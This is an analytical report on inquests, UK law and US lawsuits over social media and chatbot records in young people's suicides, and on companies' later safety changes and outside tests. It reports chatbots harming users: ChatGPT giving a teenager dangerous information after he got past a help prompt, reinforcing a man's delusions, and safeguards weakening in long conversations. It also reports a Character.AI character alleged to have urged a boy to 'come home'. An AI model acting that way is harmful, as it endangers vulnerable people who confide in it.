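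The companies had reasons for refusing some of what Walker wanted. Pinterest thought that moderating separate platforms for children and adults would divert staff and leave vulnerable adults neglected. Twitter argued that teenagers on a separate platform would lose the support of adults who might notice they were in trouble, and that deleting posts about suicidal feelings could stop friends from stepping in. Meta cited official guidance that constant parental monitoring can harm a child's sense of privacy, and pointed out that many teenagers have no formal identification to prove their age. Snap wanted Apple and Google to check ages in their app stores, which might work better than separate checks by every app but would also shift the work from Snap to those companies.

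These are stronger arguments against separate platforms and constant monitoring than against changing the algorithm. A company can leave a distressed teenager's post online for friends to answer without recommending hundreds like it to another distressed teenager. Meta accepted this distinction in principle, writing in its letter that it holds posts it recommends to a higher standard than posts it merely allows.

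### What outside tests found

Since the inquest, charities and academics have done most of the publicly visible checking of the platforms. In 2023 the foundation examined more than a thousand popular posts under hashtags linked to suicide and self-harm on Instagram, TikTok and Pinterest. The study showed what users could find under those hashtags, but not what the platforms' algorithms would recommend to them.

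A second test, the Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), examined recommendations. Researchers used accounts registered to a 15-year-old girl in the UK to view posts under such hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. In May and June 2025, they watched the short videos each service then recommended and classed 97 percent of 300 Instagram videos and 96 percent of 342 TikTok videos as likely to be harmful.

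The percentages include videos with themes of intense hopelessness that might do harm only when watched in large numbers, and the researchers had deliberately shown an interest in the subject. The Molly Rose Foundation acknowledges that its accounts did not mimic how teenagers behave. Still, the test reproduces the situation Walker described, in which a child who has looked at such material receives much more of it. Both services had added a way for young users to ask for less of something, as new rules required, but they had also added a way to ask for more, which the researchers were able to use to request more videos about suicidal thoughts.

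Surveys give a better idea of what ordinary teenagers see. The research company Revealing Reality (2025) surveyed children who spent between half an hour and two hours a day on a platform. In the past week, 31 percent of those TikTok users and 29 percent of those X users had seen at least one type of high-risk content there, compared with 13 percent for both Instagram and Pinterest and 5 percent for Snapchat. A repeat survey by the Molly Rose Foundation (2026) found small falls in a few of the most dangerous categories, including posts that make suicidal thoughts seem normal or appealing, and no change in the rest. Hedrih reported in *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* (October 2026) that about one in three English secondary school pupils had come across self-harm content in the past month. Most of those pupils had not searched for it, and it had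 typically appeared in their feeds.

In 2025, a group that included the Molly Rose Foundation and a former Meta employee tested the safety tools on Instagram's accounts for teenagers. The group judged 64 percent of the tools ineffective or missing and 17 percent fully functional, according to the foundation's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children*. Meta called the review misleading and speculative, the San Antonio Observer reported.

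The newest and broadest audit is by the Cybersafety Research Center, run by New York University and Northeastern University. From December 2025 to June 2026, its researchers posed as children and adults on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube to check whether each advertised feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. The Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing* reports that 51 of the 86 features failed. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* reports that the companies largely disputed the findings.

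Snap had told Walker that, by default, a teenager had to be friends with another user before the two could communicate directly. The auditors found that adult accounts could find and message teenagers on Snapchat without restriction. The feature may have worked in 2022 and failed later, but a coroner who relied on Snap's letter would not have known that it had failed. None of these hands-on tests after 2023 included Pinterest, which had made the most specific promises, so they cannot establish whether it kept them.

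The report may also have encouraged the companies to make the wrong kind of change, because two of Walker's concerns were about parents' access and control. Researchers at the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had moved from protecting children by default towards tools such as parental controls, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). Those tools only work if a parent knows about them and has time to use them.

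### The inquest's influence on the law

The largest change after the inquest was the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to protect children from content that promotes suicide or self-harm and makes Ofcom responsible for enforcement. Walker had recommended that the government consider both a law and a regulator, but the bill did not originate with the inquest. Ministers had introduced it in March 2022, six months before he heard the evidence. By December Donelan had reported plans to tighten the rules on age limits and create the self-harm offence. The inquest may have contributed to these plans, though Donelan did not give it as the reason in her letter.

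The Open Rights Group's *Molly Russell inquest and the online platforms debate* warned against making policy in reaction to one death. The civil-liberties group accepted that there were good reasons to intervene, but thought the bill defined harmful content so vaguely that platforms would either miss dangerous posts or block posts of public value. It wanted a separate law to allow a joint solution involving communities, social services and the platforms. The government had been consulting on online harms for years, so the bill was not a hasty response to the inquest. The fear of excessive blocking is harder to dismiss, because the later tests checked for harmful posts that platforms had missed and did not count helpful ones they had removed.

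The inquest more plausibly influenced the rules on evidence. Section 101 of the Act allows Ofcom to obtain information from online services for an investigation into a child's death. In April 2024 the House of Lords debated amendments meant to make coroners' access to such data work in practice. Baroness Kidron, who had pressed for them, cited what Molly's inquest had revealed in open court, according to the record on Parallel Parliament. Other members credited Kidron's persistence and the campaigning of bereaved families, so the inquest was one influence among several. Parliament later added powers to make companies retain data, which Walker had raised and the government's reply had ignored.

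Families do not think these powers are enough. In November 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation and other campaigners asked ministers to place technology companies under a duty of candour, which would require them to volunteer relevant evidence to a coroner. Their letter, *Extending the Duty of Candour to tech companies*, argues that regulation has given companies a stronger motive to delay, because what they disclose at an inquest could now also interest Ofcom.

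## The Leo Barber and Luca Walker inquests: who can obtain the records

A duty of candour can help a coroner only if the company that holds the records is allowed to hand them over. After Leo Barber died in 2023, Google told a British coroner that it could not release the data because American law applied to it. At another inquest, in March 2026, the evidence about Luca Walker's use of ChatGPT came from his phone. Parliament has passed three Acts since 2023 that deal with such records, but it wrote them mainly with children and social media in mind. They may not help a coroner when the person who died was an adult or was talking to a chatbot.

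### Google's answer to Leo Barber's coroner

Leo was 16 and in the care of crisis mental health services when he took his own life. In the PFD report *Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025), assistant coroner Edmund Gritt found that an online forum about suicide had probably reinforced Leo's decision and so contributed to his death. Leo had joined the forum three months earlier with a Gmail address and read it on an Android phone. Gritt wanted Google's records of what Leo had done online.

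He sent Ofcom a Schedule 5 notice, a formal demand for evidence under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, to get it to use its section 101 power, but Google provided nothing.

Google gave its reasons in a reply dated 3 December 2025, a day before the deadline for responding to the PFD report. Google LLC, which is incorporated in Delaware, usually provides Google's services to people in the UK. It controls the data and has to obey American law, including the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when a provider may disclose the content of stored communications. Google did not think any of the Act's exceptions applied. Gritt took no position on whether that was right.

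Google added that it had told Ofcom it could not comply with a formal notice "if one had been issued". This suggests that Ofcom never served one, which would explain why the official figures show no refusals. According to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025), Ofcom had issued seven draft and six final notices seeking information for coroners by 18 November 2025, and no service had failed to supply the information required. Ofcom normally sends a draft first. If a company objects to the draft and Ofcom goes no further, the coroner gets nothing, but the figures do not count this as a refusal. The figures do suggest that the power works with some companies, though Ofcom may not name them.

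Gritt got his evidence because Leo's parents could give the police what they believed were Leo's usernames and passwords. Without them, he wrote, his investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete". Even with them, nobody could establish what other material Leo had read on the forum, though his posts showed that he had read some. The parents of a child who used a chatbot would depend on the developer for any saved chats unless they too were lucky enough to be able to open the account.

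Gritt argued that inquests prevent deaths cumulatively, so a company beyond their reach is itself a risk to life. Google replied, as the law required, but offered no change in how it treats requests for records. It described its safeguards for searches about suicide, noted that nothing in the report suggested Leo had found the forum through Google Search, and said it was discussing access to records with Ofcom and the government. Google may have been the wrong recipient for this concern, because although it could test its reading of the law in an American court, only governments can remove the conflict between the two countries' laws. Gritt sent a copy of the report to Ofcom but listed no government department among the recipients.

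### The evidence from Luca Walker's phone

Luca Walker, a teenager, died in May 2025, and Winchester Coroner's Court recorded his death as suicide. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, a summary of press coverage, outlines the evidence. Police forensic work showed that Luca had asked ChatGPT about ending his life at about half past midnight, before he died. Detective Sergeant Garry Knight told the court that ChatGPT had a prompt urging users to seek help, but that Luca got past it and received dangerous information. Officers also found 14 farewell messages on the phone. His parents had not known he was struggling.

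OpenAI said it was updating ChatGPT to detect distress better and direct users to support. It had been describing similar work since at least August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued it, so the statement is poor evidence that Luca's death changed anything.

In a case like this, a coroner can learn the most important facts from the person's phone: what the person asked, when they asked it, and how the chatbot replied. The phone would not ordinarily show whether the developer's systems had flagged the conversation or whether any staff saw it, so the coroner can learn that a safeguard failed without learning why.

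The police also relied on a phone in the case of Charlotte Leader, who was 23. Her last recorded activity, on 30 July 2024, was a series of messages asking ChatGPT for help, according to Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*. No one found her for about a year. A pathologist could not determine the cause of death, and the inquest reached an open conclusion. Because she was an adult, section 101 would not have applied.

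No PFD report appears to have followed Luca's inquest. As of early December 2026, no coroner in any country appears to have sent a developer a formal warning about its chatbot. Gritt's report is not an exception, although Google makes the chatbot Gemini, because the report concerned the forum and the missing records. A warning may exist that the public has not seen, since the Chief Coroner publishes most reports but not all, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. A coroner may also have decided not to write because the developer had already announced a fix. OpenAI is an obvious candidate to receive a recommendation from the Tumbler Ridge jury.

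### How the section 101 power works

The power took effect on 1 April 2024. A request in England and Wales goes through these stages:

1. A coroner who is investigating a child's death sends Ofcom a Schedule 5 notice describing the information needed.
2. Ofcom decides whether to act. Ofcom (2024) explains that it "may decide" to issue a request, so the coroner cannot insist.
3. Ofcom sends the online service a draft notice and then, usually, a final one.
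4. The service supplies information about the child's use of it, including what the child saw, how the service came to show it and how the child responded.
5. Ofcom uses this to answer the coroner.

Coroners had struggled to obtain records without a regulator as an intermediary. Official guidance from April 2024, quoted by the law firm Bevan Brittan, describes their difficulty working out which company to write to and how to word a request so that it produced something useful. Ofcom deals with these companies routinely and is better placed to know what they store.

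The biggest limit is that Ofcom can't help if the person who died was 18 or over, so the coroner has to write to the company directly. Many of the people whose deaths have been linked to chatbots were adults, including Sophie Rottenberg and Bowen Wan. A coroner investigating a similar death in England could still demand documents, but an American developer could give the same answer as Google.

Public inquiries have a similar problem. The inquiry into the 2024 Southport attack, in which three girls died, examined what the attacker had viewed online. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the inquiry described inquiries' powers to obtain information about social media use as inadequate in its report.

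Bereaved parents can also ask a company for their child's data themselves. The Online Safety Act requires some services to deal with such requests, and Ofcom consulted until March 2026 on guidance for handling them. Ofcom proposed a simple complaints process with a named person or team in charge and a clear deadline for replies. But the guidance cannot settle whether American law lets companies release the messages.

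### Keeping records before a company deletes them

A right to demand records is little use if the company has already erased them. Julian "Jools" Sweeney died in April 2022, aged 14, and his inquest that September lasted less than half an hour. A detective with no forensic training had looked through his phone by hand. TikTok would not give the detective data without a court order, which she could not get because she was not investigating a serious enough crime.

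Jools's mother, Ellen Roome, sold her business to investigate. She found two more TikTok accounts that she believed were his, and in July 2026 the High Court ordered a new inquest. *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire* (Warby and Williams, 2026) records TikTok's evidence that it had deleted some data about Jools's behaviour under its normal policy before anyone told it of his death. It still had his login records and lists of videos he had liked. The coroner had not contacted the company for the first inquest.

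The judges took no view on whether TikTok had contributed to the death, and several of their reasons for a new inquest had nothing to do with the company. They mentioned section 101 but did not need to decide what it would allow. The case still shows how evidence disappears when a company follows its routine and nobody asks it to stop.

Parliament addressed this in section 124 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An earlier bill would have applied the duty to keep data only where the coroner suspected suicide. Campaigners objected that this would leave out, for example, children who had been murdered. The government dropped the condition, a decision 5Rights welcomed. Section 124 came fully into force on 30 September 2025, under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2025*.

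Under section 124, the coroner gives Ofcom the child's name, date of birth and known email addresses, and names the services that seem relevant. Ofcom must then send those services a data preservation notice. Under the original terms, as described in Outer Temple Chambers' *Legal Update*, the service has to keep the information for a year, which Ofcom can extend by six months. Deliberately deleting the information is a crime for which senior managers may be liable. Ofcom skips the draft stage for these notices because a delay could defeat their purpose. Ofcom had issued 12 notices by mid-November 2025, and its *Statement* (2025) announced its final guidance that December.

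This still relies on a coroner realising quickly that a child's online activity might matter. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to remove that step. Under a provision that campaigners call Jools' Law, a coroner must tell Ofcom within five working days of learning that a child aged 5 to 17 has died, unless the death needs no investigation or the coroner is satisfied that the child's internet use is irrelevant. Ofcom then automatically issues preservation notices. The main duties were not yet in force in late July 2026 (Doughty Street Chambers, 2026).

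The new law also requires companies to keep the data for only six months after a coroner's notification, down from a year, though the period can be extended. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron objected that 45 percent of inquests take longer than six months and 18 percent take more than a year. Leo Barber's took almost 22 months from his death. In nearly half of all cases, someone will have to remember to extend the notice, and the family may have no way to know whether anyone has. Kidron also thought the exception for irrelevant data was too broad, because coroners have often underestimated what online records might contain.

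### Which chatbots the law covers

These powers apply mainly to services that the Online Safety Act regulates, and Parliament did not write the Act with chatbots in mind. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers a chatbot if it is part of a service where users share content with each other, if it searches more than one website or database, or if it can produce pornography. The Act does not cover a chatbot that does none of these things and only lets people talk to it.

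ChatGPT can search the web, so the Act probably covers at least some of what it does. A companion chatbot that answers only from its own model may be exempt, even if a child regularly confides in it. A coroner's access to records can therefore depend on a product feature that had nothing to do with the death. In a letter about the 2026 bill, ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) acknowledged that the Online Safety Act applies unevenly to generative AI and leaves some services unregulated.

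Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that could close this gap by extending Ofcom's information powers to AI services. But the regulations must concern illegal AI-generated content or the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. Encouraging suicide is a crime, so the regulations could cover a chatbot that urged a child to die. A chatbot that agreed with a child's hopelessness for months, or failed to suggest telling a parent, might not produce anything illegal. If ministers confined the information powers to illegal content, coroners might still be unable to get the records in cases where the chatbot's role in the death is hardest to judge.

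Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have put forward draft regulations by then.

### The American routes

A company may keep a chatbot's records in the United States even if British law fully covers the chatbot. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect the privacy of messages that companies carry or store for the public. The Act bans those companies from disclosing the content of the messages, with exceptions that include a warrant and the consent of the sender or recipient. None of the lawful ways to get the content suits a British coroner.

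| Route | Who can use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent from the estate | The executor or administrator of the user's estate | Consent allows the company to disclose content but does not force it to |
| American court order | Relatives or the estate | The family has to apply to a court in the United States |
| Civil subpoena | A party to a lawsuit | American courts have generally held that a subpoena alone cannot make a provider disclose message content |
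| Search warrant | American police and prosecutors | A judge must find probable cause that the records contain evidence of a crime |
| UK–US agreements on criminal evidence | British police and prosecutors | They cover criminal investigations, and most suicides do not lead to one |

Massachusetts's highest court accepted the first route in 2017, when it held that the administrators of a dead man's estate could consent on his behalf to the release of his Yahoo emails. Most American states have also adopted a model law on digital property, which generally lets a company ask for evidence that the user had agreed to disclosure, for example in a will or through the company's own settings. One such setting, Google's Inactive Account Manager, lets users choose who receives some of their data after they die, but few 16-year-olds will have used it.

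Google recommends the second route to families. In its reply to Gritt, it offered families a template for the court order and said it acts quickly once it receives an order. This helps, but a bereaved family in London would still need to bring a case in a foreign court to get evidence for an official British investigation.

Google's reading of the law may also be too strict. Kidron told the House of Lords that a minister had written to her that interpretation of the Stored Communications Act "is not settled" and that officials, Ofcom and companies were looking for a solution. She complained that the government had promised nearly two years earlier to make this a priority.

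The Act might restrict a chatbot developer less than an email provider for two reasons. First, an email passes through Google on its way to somebody else, whereas a user addresses a message to ChatGPT, so OpenAI is arguably the recipient and could consent to disclosure itself. However, a user may think of the service as a private place to store thoughts, which is close to what Congress wanted to protect. Second, the Act restricts content more tightly than other records, so even if a company cannot disclose the transcript, it may be able to tell a foreign coroner when the person used the chatbot and which model replied. Google gave Gritt neither content nor other records.

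The deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, raise a further difficulty because Adams's estate, which sought the chat records, was not acting for the user. Soelberg, a 56-year-old whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had posted hours of video online in which he scrolled through his ChatGPT conversations, so part of the record was already public. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025 and alleged that OpenAI had declined to provide the full chat history.

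OpenAI had an arguable reason to withhold the chats, because they were Soelberg's and an executor for Adams could not consent on his behalf. Users would have little privacy if anyone who blamed them for a death could obtain their conversations on request. But the clips Soelberg published don't show what he left out, and OpenAI could read the full chats. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had also relied on Adam Raine's full chat history to defend itself. A company that can use complete records when they help its case should not decide whether the other side sees them. A court can deal with this by ordering disclosure to the lawyers under a confidentiality order, but an estate that has not sued does not have that option.

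### What to ask a developer for

A transcript does not fully explain why a chatbot replied as it did, so a coroner or lawyer who makes a formal request should also ask for several other records.

| Record | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Complete transcript, with times, uploaded files and any replies the user asked the chatbot to redo | The order of events, and whether an extract is misleading |
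| Model version | Whether the model is still in use, and which one to test |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model and the user does not normally see | Whether the company's own instructions encouraged the reply |
| Memory, the details about a user that the service carries over from earlier chats | Whether a reply drew on past conversations, such as an earlier mention of suicide |
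| Safety flags and any notes by staff | What the company detected, when, and what it did |
| Account details, including stated age and parental controls | Whether protections for children should have applied |
| Deleted and temporary chats | Whether the visible history is complete |

The flags are especially important because they bear on what the company could have known. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages as self-harm content. His transcript would show how often he mentioned suicide, but not how the software had classified those messages. If OpenAI's staff read a chat, there may also be a record of what they decided.

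Deleted and temporary chats are the most urgent records to obtain. The service does not save temporary chats in the user's history. In 2025, OpenAI's published policy was to keep ordinary chats until the user deleted them, and to erase deleted and temporary chats within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep them. Sophie Rottenberg's parents found her conversations five months after her death. OpenAI would probably have erased anything she had deleted or written in a temporary chat by then.

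Jools' Law could be fast enough to save some of this material. If a child deleted a chat two weeks before dying, OpenAI would have about 16 days after the death to erase it. The coroner has five working days to notify Ofcom, which would then have a week or so to identify the right service and account. Children often have several accounts, as Doughty Street Chambers warn, and a parent may not know about any of them.

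Developers can keep deleted chats when required to. In May 2025 an American judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. OpenAI objected that this overrode users' choices to delete their chats. A notice about one dead person's account would affect far fewer people.

Coroners also need people who can interpret the records they receive. Doughty Street Chambers point out that coroners' courts may lack the technical skill to examine large amounts of data, and that adults can badly misread messages between teenagers. A coroner with no staff to review a log as long as Bowen Wan's might have to rely on the developer's summary or on extracts chosen by the family's lawyers.

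### The privacy of the dead and of other people

UK data protection law covers only living people, so it does not stop a company from disclosing what a dead person wrote about themselves. But a chat log can be more intimate than almost any other record. A woman whose job was to read such messages felt as if she were reading people's diaries, according to the Pulitzer Center. Some users tell a chatbot things because they do not want their parents to know, and at an inquest the parents are usually among the first to see the evidence.

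The chats also contain information about people who are still alive. A teenager might describe a friend's eating disorder or accuse a relative of abuse, and those people have had no chance to object or correct the account. The High Court's judgment about Jools Sweeney illustrates the risk. It is public, names several of his young friends and describes some of their contact with him, though the judges stressed that the friends were only possible witnesses.

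The government shortened the preservation period to six months to protect privacy. The notices will be automatic, so companies will have to keep data about many children whose deaths had nothing to do with the internet, and the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on human rights, gives this as the reason for the change. Baroness Barran suggested in the Lords that companies could instead keep the data until the inquest ended and then delete it automatically. Her proposal seems better for both protecting privacy and preserving evidence, because data from a short inquest would be deleted sooner than under a fixed six months, and families would not have to rely on someone remembering to apply for an extension.

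Storing a record that nobody reads is a much smaller intrusion than disclosing it, so most of the privacy protection has to come when the coroner requests the data and decides who may see it. A coroner can limit a request to the weeks before the death, read the material before deciding what the family needs to see, and keep friends' names out of the public hearing. The developer could remove the names, much as Meta did before Molly Russell's inquest, but it would then be choosing what to hide in an investigation of its own product. It would be safer for the coroner to receive the full record and decide what to remove.

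## The Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine lawsuits and the changes that followed

An American lawsuit can give a bereaved family records that a British coroner may never see, including a company's internal emails and test results. The company may also have to pay damages, which a coroner can't award. In the two best-known cases, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, and Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of theirs, Adam. Neither case has produced a verdict on whether the chatbot contributed to the death, but both companies changed their products after the families sued.

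### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, where users create characters and talk to them. His mother alleges that he became emotionally dependent on one character, that it engaged him in sexual role play, and that it urged him to come home to it in their last conversation. In October 2024 she sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her lawyers later described the suit as the country's first wrongful-death case against an AI company, in a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

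Garcia's claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a service producing ideas and expressions, and that the First Amendment protects these as speech, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. If the court had accepted this argument, the case could have ended before the company disclosed much about how it built the service.

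In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage she declined to hold that the characters' words were protected speech. She also kept the founders in the case because of their personal involvement, and found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google knew of the dangers and gave the company significant help, according to Tech Justice Law. A judge ruling this early assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about why Sewell died.

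Her focus on design made internal evidence more relevant. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that a developer that wins such a case may still have to disclose its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments well before trial.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on terms they did not disclose.

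### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself and told him how to do it. They sued on 26 August 2025, and that October they added an allegation that OpenAI had twice relaxed its written rules on self-harm in the year before he died.

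OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It relies on his full chat history and argues that he broke its terms of use. It also argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, a question on which American courts are divided, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service affects what the Raines have to prove. Under strict product liability, a family must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the company was careless. The Raines argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, they will have to rely on claims such as negligence, where the company's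 conduct is the main issue.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge joined the Raines' case with 11 others for shared management, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The arrangement lets one judge settle common questions without contradictory rulings, and lets the families share what they learn from OpenAI's records. But the order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over. Until then, the parties couldn't ask the court to resolve disputes about disclosure, though they still had to discuss outstanding requests in good faith.

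By December 2026 the joint proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

### What OpenAI knew about long conversations

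On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which explains that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intentions, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. The company also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and failed to block a reply.

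The post does not name Adam, but it describes a fault that could matter a great deal to someone who had confided in ChatGPT for months. An inquest would have had trouble discovering it from a single chat log, because seeing the pattern requires comparing many long conversations with short ones.

OpenAI had earlier evidence that heavy use might be a problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, for the *New York Times*, that the company had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before 2024, when it introduced a more humanlike voice. That autumn, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT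 most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not establish that ChatGPT harmed them, since people who are already lonely may use it more.

The researchers thought of encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told the journalists that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not adopt the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

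OpenAI's monitoring had a different gap. Its software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, but flags are only useful if they lead to a response. OpenAI's August 2025 post described a small team that reviewed conversations about harming other people and could ban accounts, but no similar review for users who might harm themselves. The Pulitzer Center's account of overstretched reviewers suggests that more flags would have achieved little without more staff to read them.

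### Did the deaths lead to the changes?

The main events at the two companies happened in the same order, though OpenAI moved faster.

| Step | Character.AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Sewell Setzer, February 2024 | Adam Raine, April 2025 |
| Lawsuit | October 2024 | August 2025 |
| Publicity | National press coverage from October 2024; Garcia's testimony to the US Senate, September 2025 | National press coverage from August 2025; Matthew Raine's testimony at the same hearing |
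| Regulators' steps | Texas investigation, December 2024; Federal Trade Commission inquiry, September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission inquiry, September 2025; multistate subpoena, June 2026; lawsuits by nine states, June and October 2026 |
| Main product changes | New limits for minors, October 2024; end of open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Parental controls and routing, September 2025; age prediction, January 2026; retirement of GPT-4o, February 2026; ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 |

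Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations 21 months after Sewell died and 13 months after his mother sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued. The lawsuits seem to have done more than the deaths to prompt these changes, perhaps because the companies did not know about the deaths or did not expect anyone else to find out.

Both companies were changing their products constantly, but their own explanations help to connect some of the changes to a lawsuit.

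| Change | Probable role of the death or lawsuit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's new limits for minors | Hastened | The company announced them on the day Garcia sued |
| End of open-ended chat for under-18s | Prompted indirectly | The company cited news reports and questions from regulators |
| OpenAI's account of weakening safeguards | Hastened | OpenAI wrote that it had planned to publish later but that recent cases made it important to share more now |
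| Break reminders | Little from the Raine lawsuit | Researchers had suggested them months earlier, and OpenAI introduced them before the family sued |
| Parental controls | Probably hastened | OpenAI announced the plan on the day of the lawsuit |
| Routing of sensitive conversations to a reasoning model | Probably hastened | OpenAI announced it a week after the lawsuit |
| Age prediction | Probably hastened by publicity | OpenAI announced the plan on the day Adam's father testified to the Senate |
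| Retirement of GPT-4o | Already under way | OpenAI had first withdrawn the model almost three weeks before the lawsuit |

The last row concerns GPT-4o, the model Adam used. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when launching GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because users complained. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good the following February, saying that few people still chose it. Many of the complaints came from users attached to GPT-4o's warmth, which plaintiffs blame for making people dependent. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI more willing to disappoint those users, but its stated reason doesn't establish that.

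Character.AI's ban is the clearest case of a lawsuit leading to a major change, though indirectly. Garcia's lawsuit brought press attention, regulators began asking questions, and the company then removed a central feature of its service for an entire age group, although no court had ordered it to. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than its competitors', according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

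### How OpenAI measured its improvements

OpenAI has published several figures, all from its own measurements, on how much better its models now respond to people in distress.

| Date | What OpenAI compared | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 with GPT-4o, in mental health emergencies | More than 25% fewer unwanted responses |
| October 2025 | An updated GPT-5 with the previous version, in several kinds of sensitive conversation | 65% to 80% fewer unwanted responses |
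| May 2026 | Models before and after an update, in long single conversations | Safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant before and after an update, with warning signs spread over several conversations | Safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others |

Percentages like these can hide how often a model still fails. In October 2025, OpenAI also reported results from an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated model met the company's standard 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. The failure rate fell by about three fifths, but roughly one response in 11 was still unsatisfactory.

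OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the May 2026 figures without the underlying success rates. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of safe responses grew by half, the earlier share was at most two thirds, because a higher share would now exceed 100 percent. OpenAI designed the test conversations to be difficult, so the share would have been higher in ordinary use. But before this update, nine months after OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards weakened in long chats, its models were apparently still failing at least a third of its own tests of the problem.

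The update introduced what OpenAI calls safety summaries. A separate model writes short notes about worrying things a user has said, and ChatGPT can consult them in later conversations. This context matters because a request that looks harmless alone may be alarming after what the person wrote the day before. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could lead ChatGPT to misjudge someone, and the user may not know that the note exists. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, so an investigator would need to ask for them quickly.

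OpenAI's claim of progress has some outside support. The MIT lab that had worked on the earlier study found that the newer model responded significantly better in simulated mental health crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

### What Common Sense Media found

The most detailed outside test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. The group was already testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens that August, and it repeated the same prompts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in total. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for referral to some kind of crisis help.

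| ChatGPT's response to those 201 prompts | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

On suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT offered some resource 88 percent of the time in both rounds, but it named a hotline less often after the launch (77 percent, down from 88 percent). Hotline referrals also fell for depression, from 63 percent to 3 percent, but rose for substance use, from 4 percent to 58 percent.

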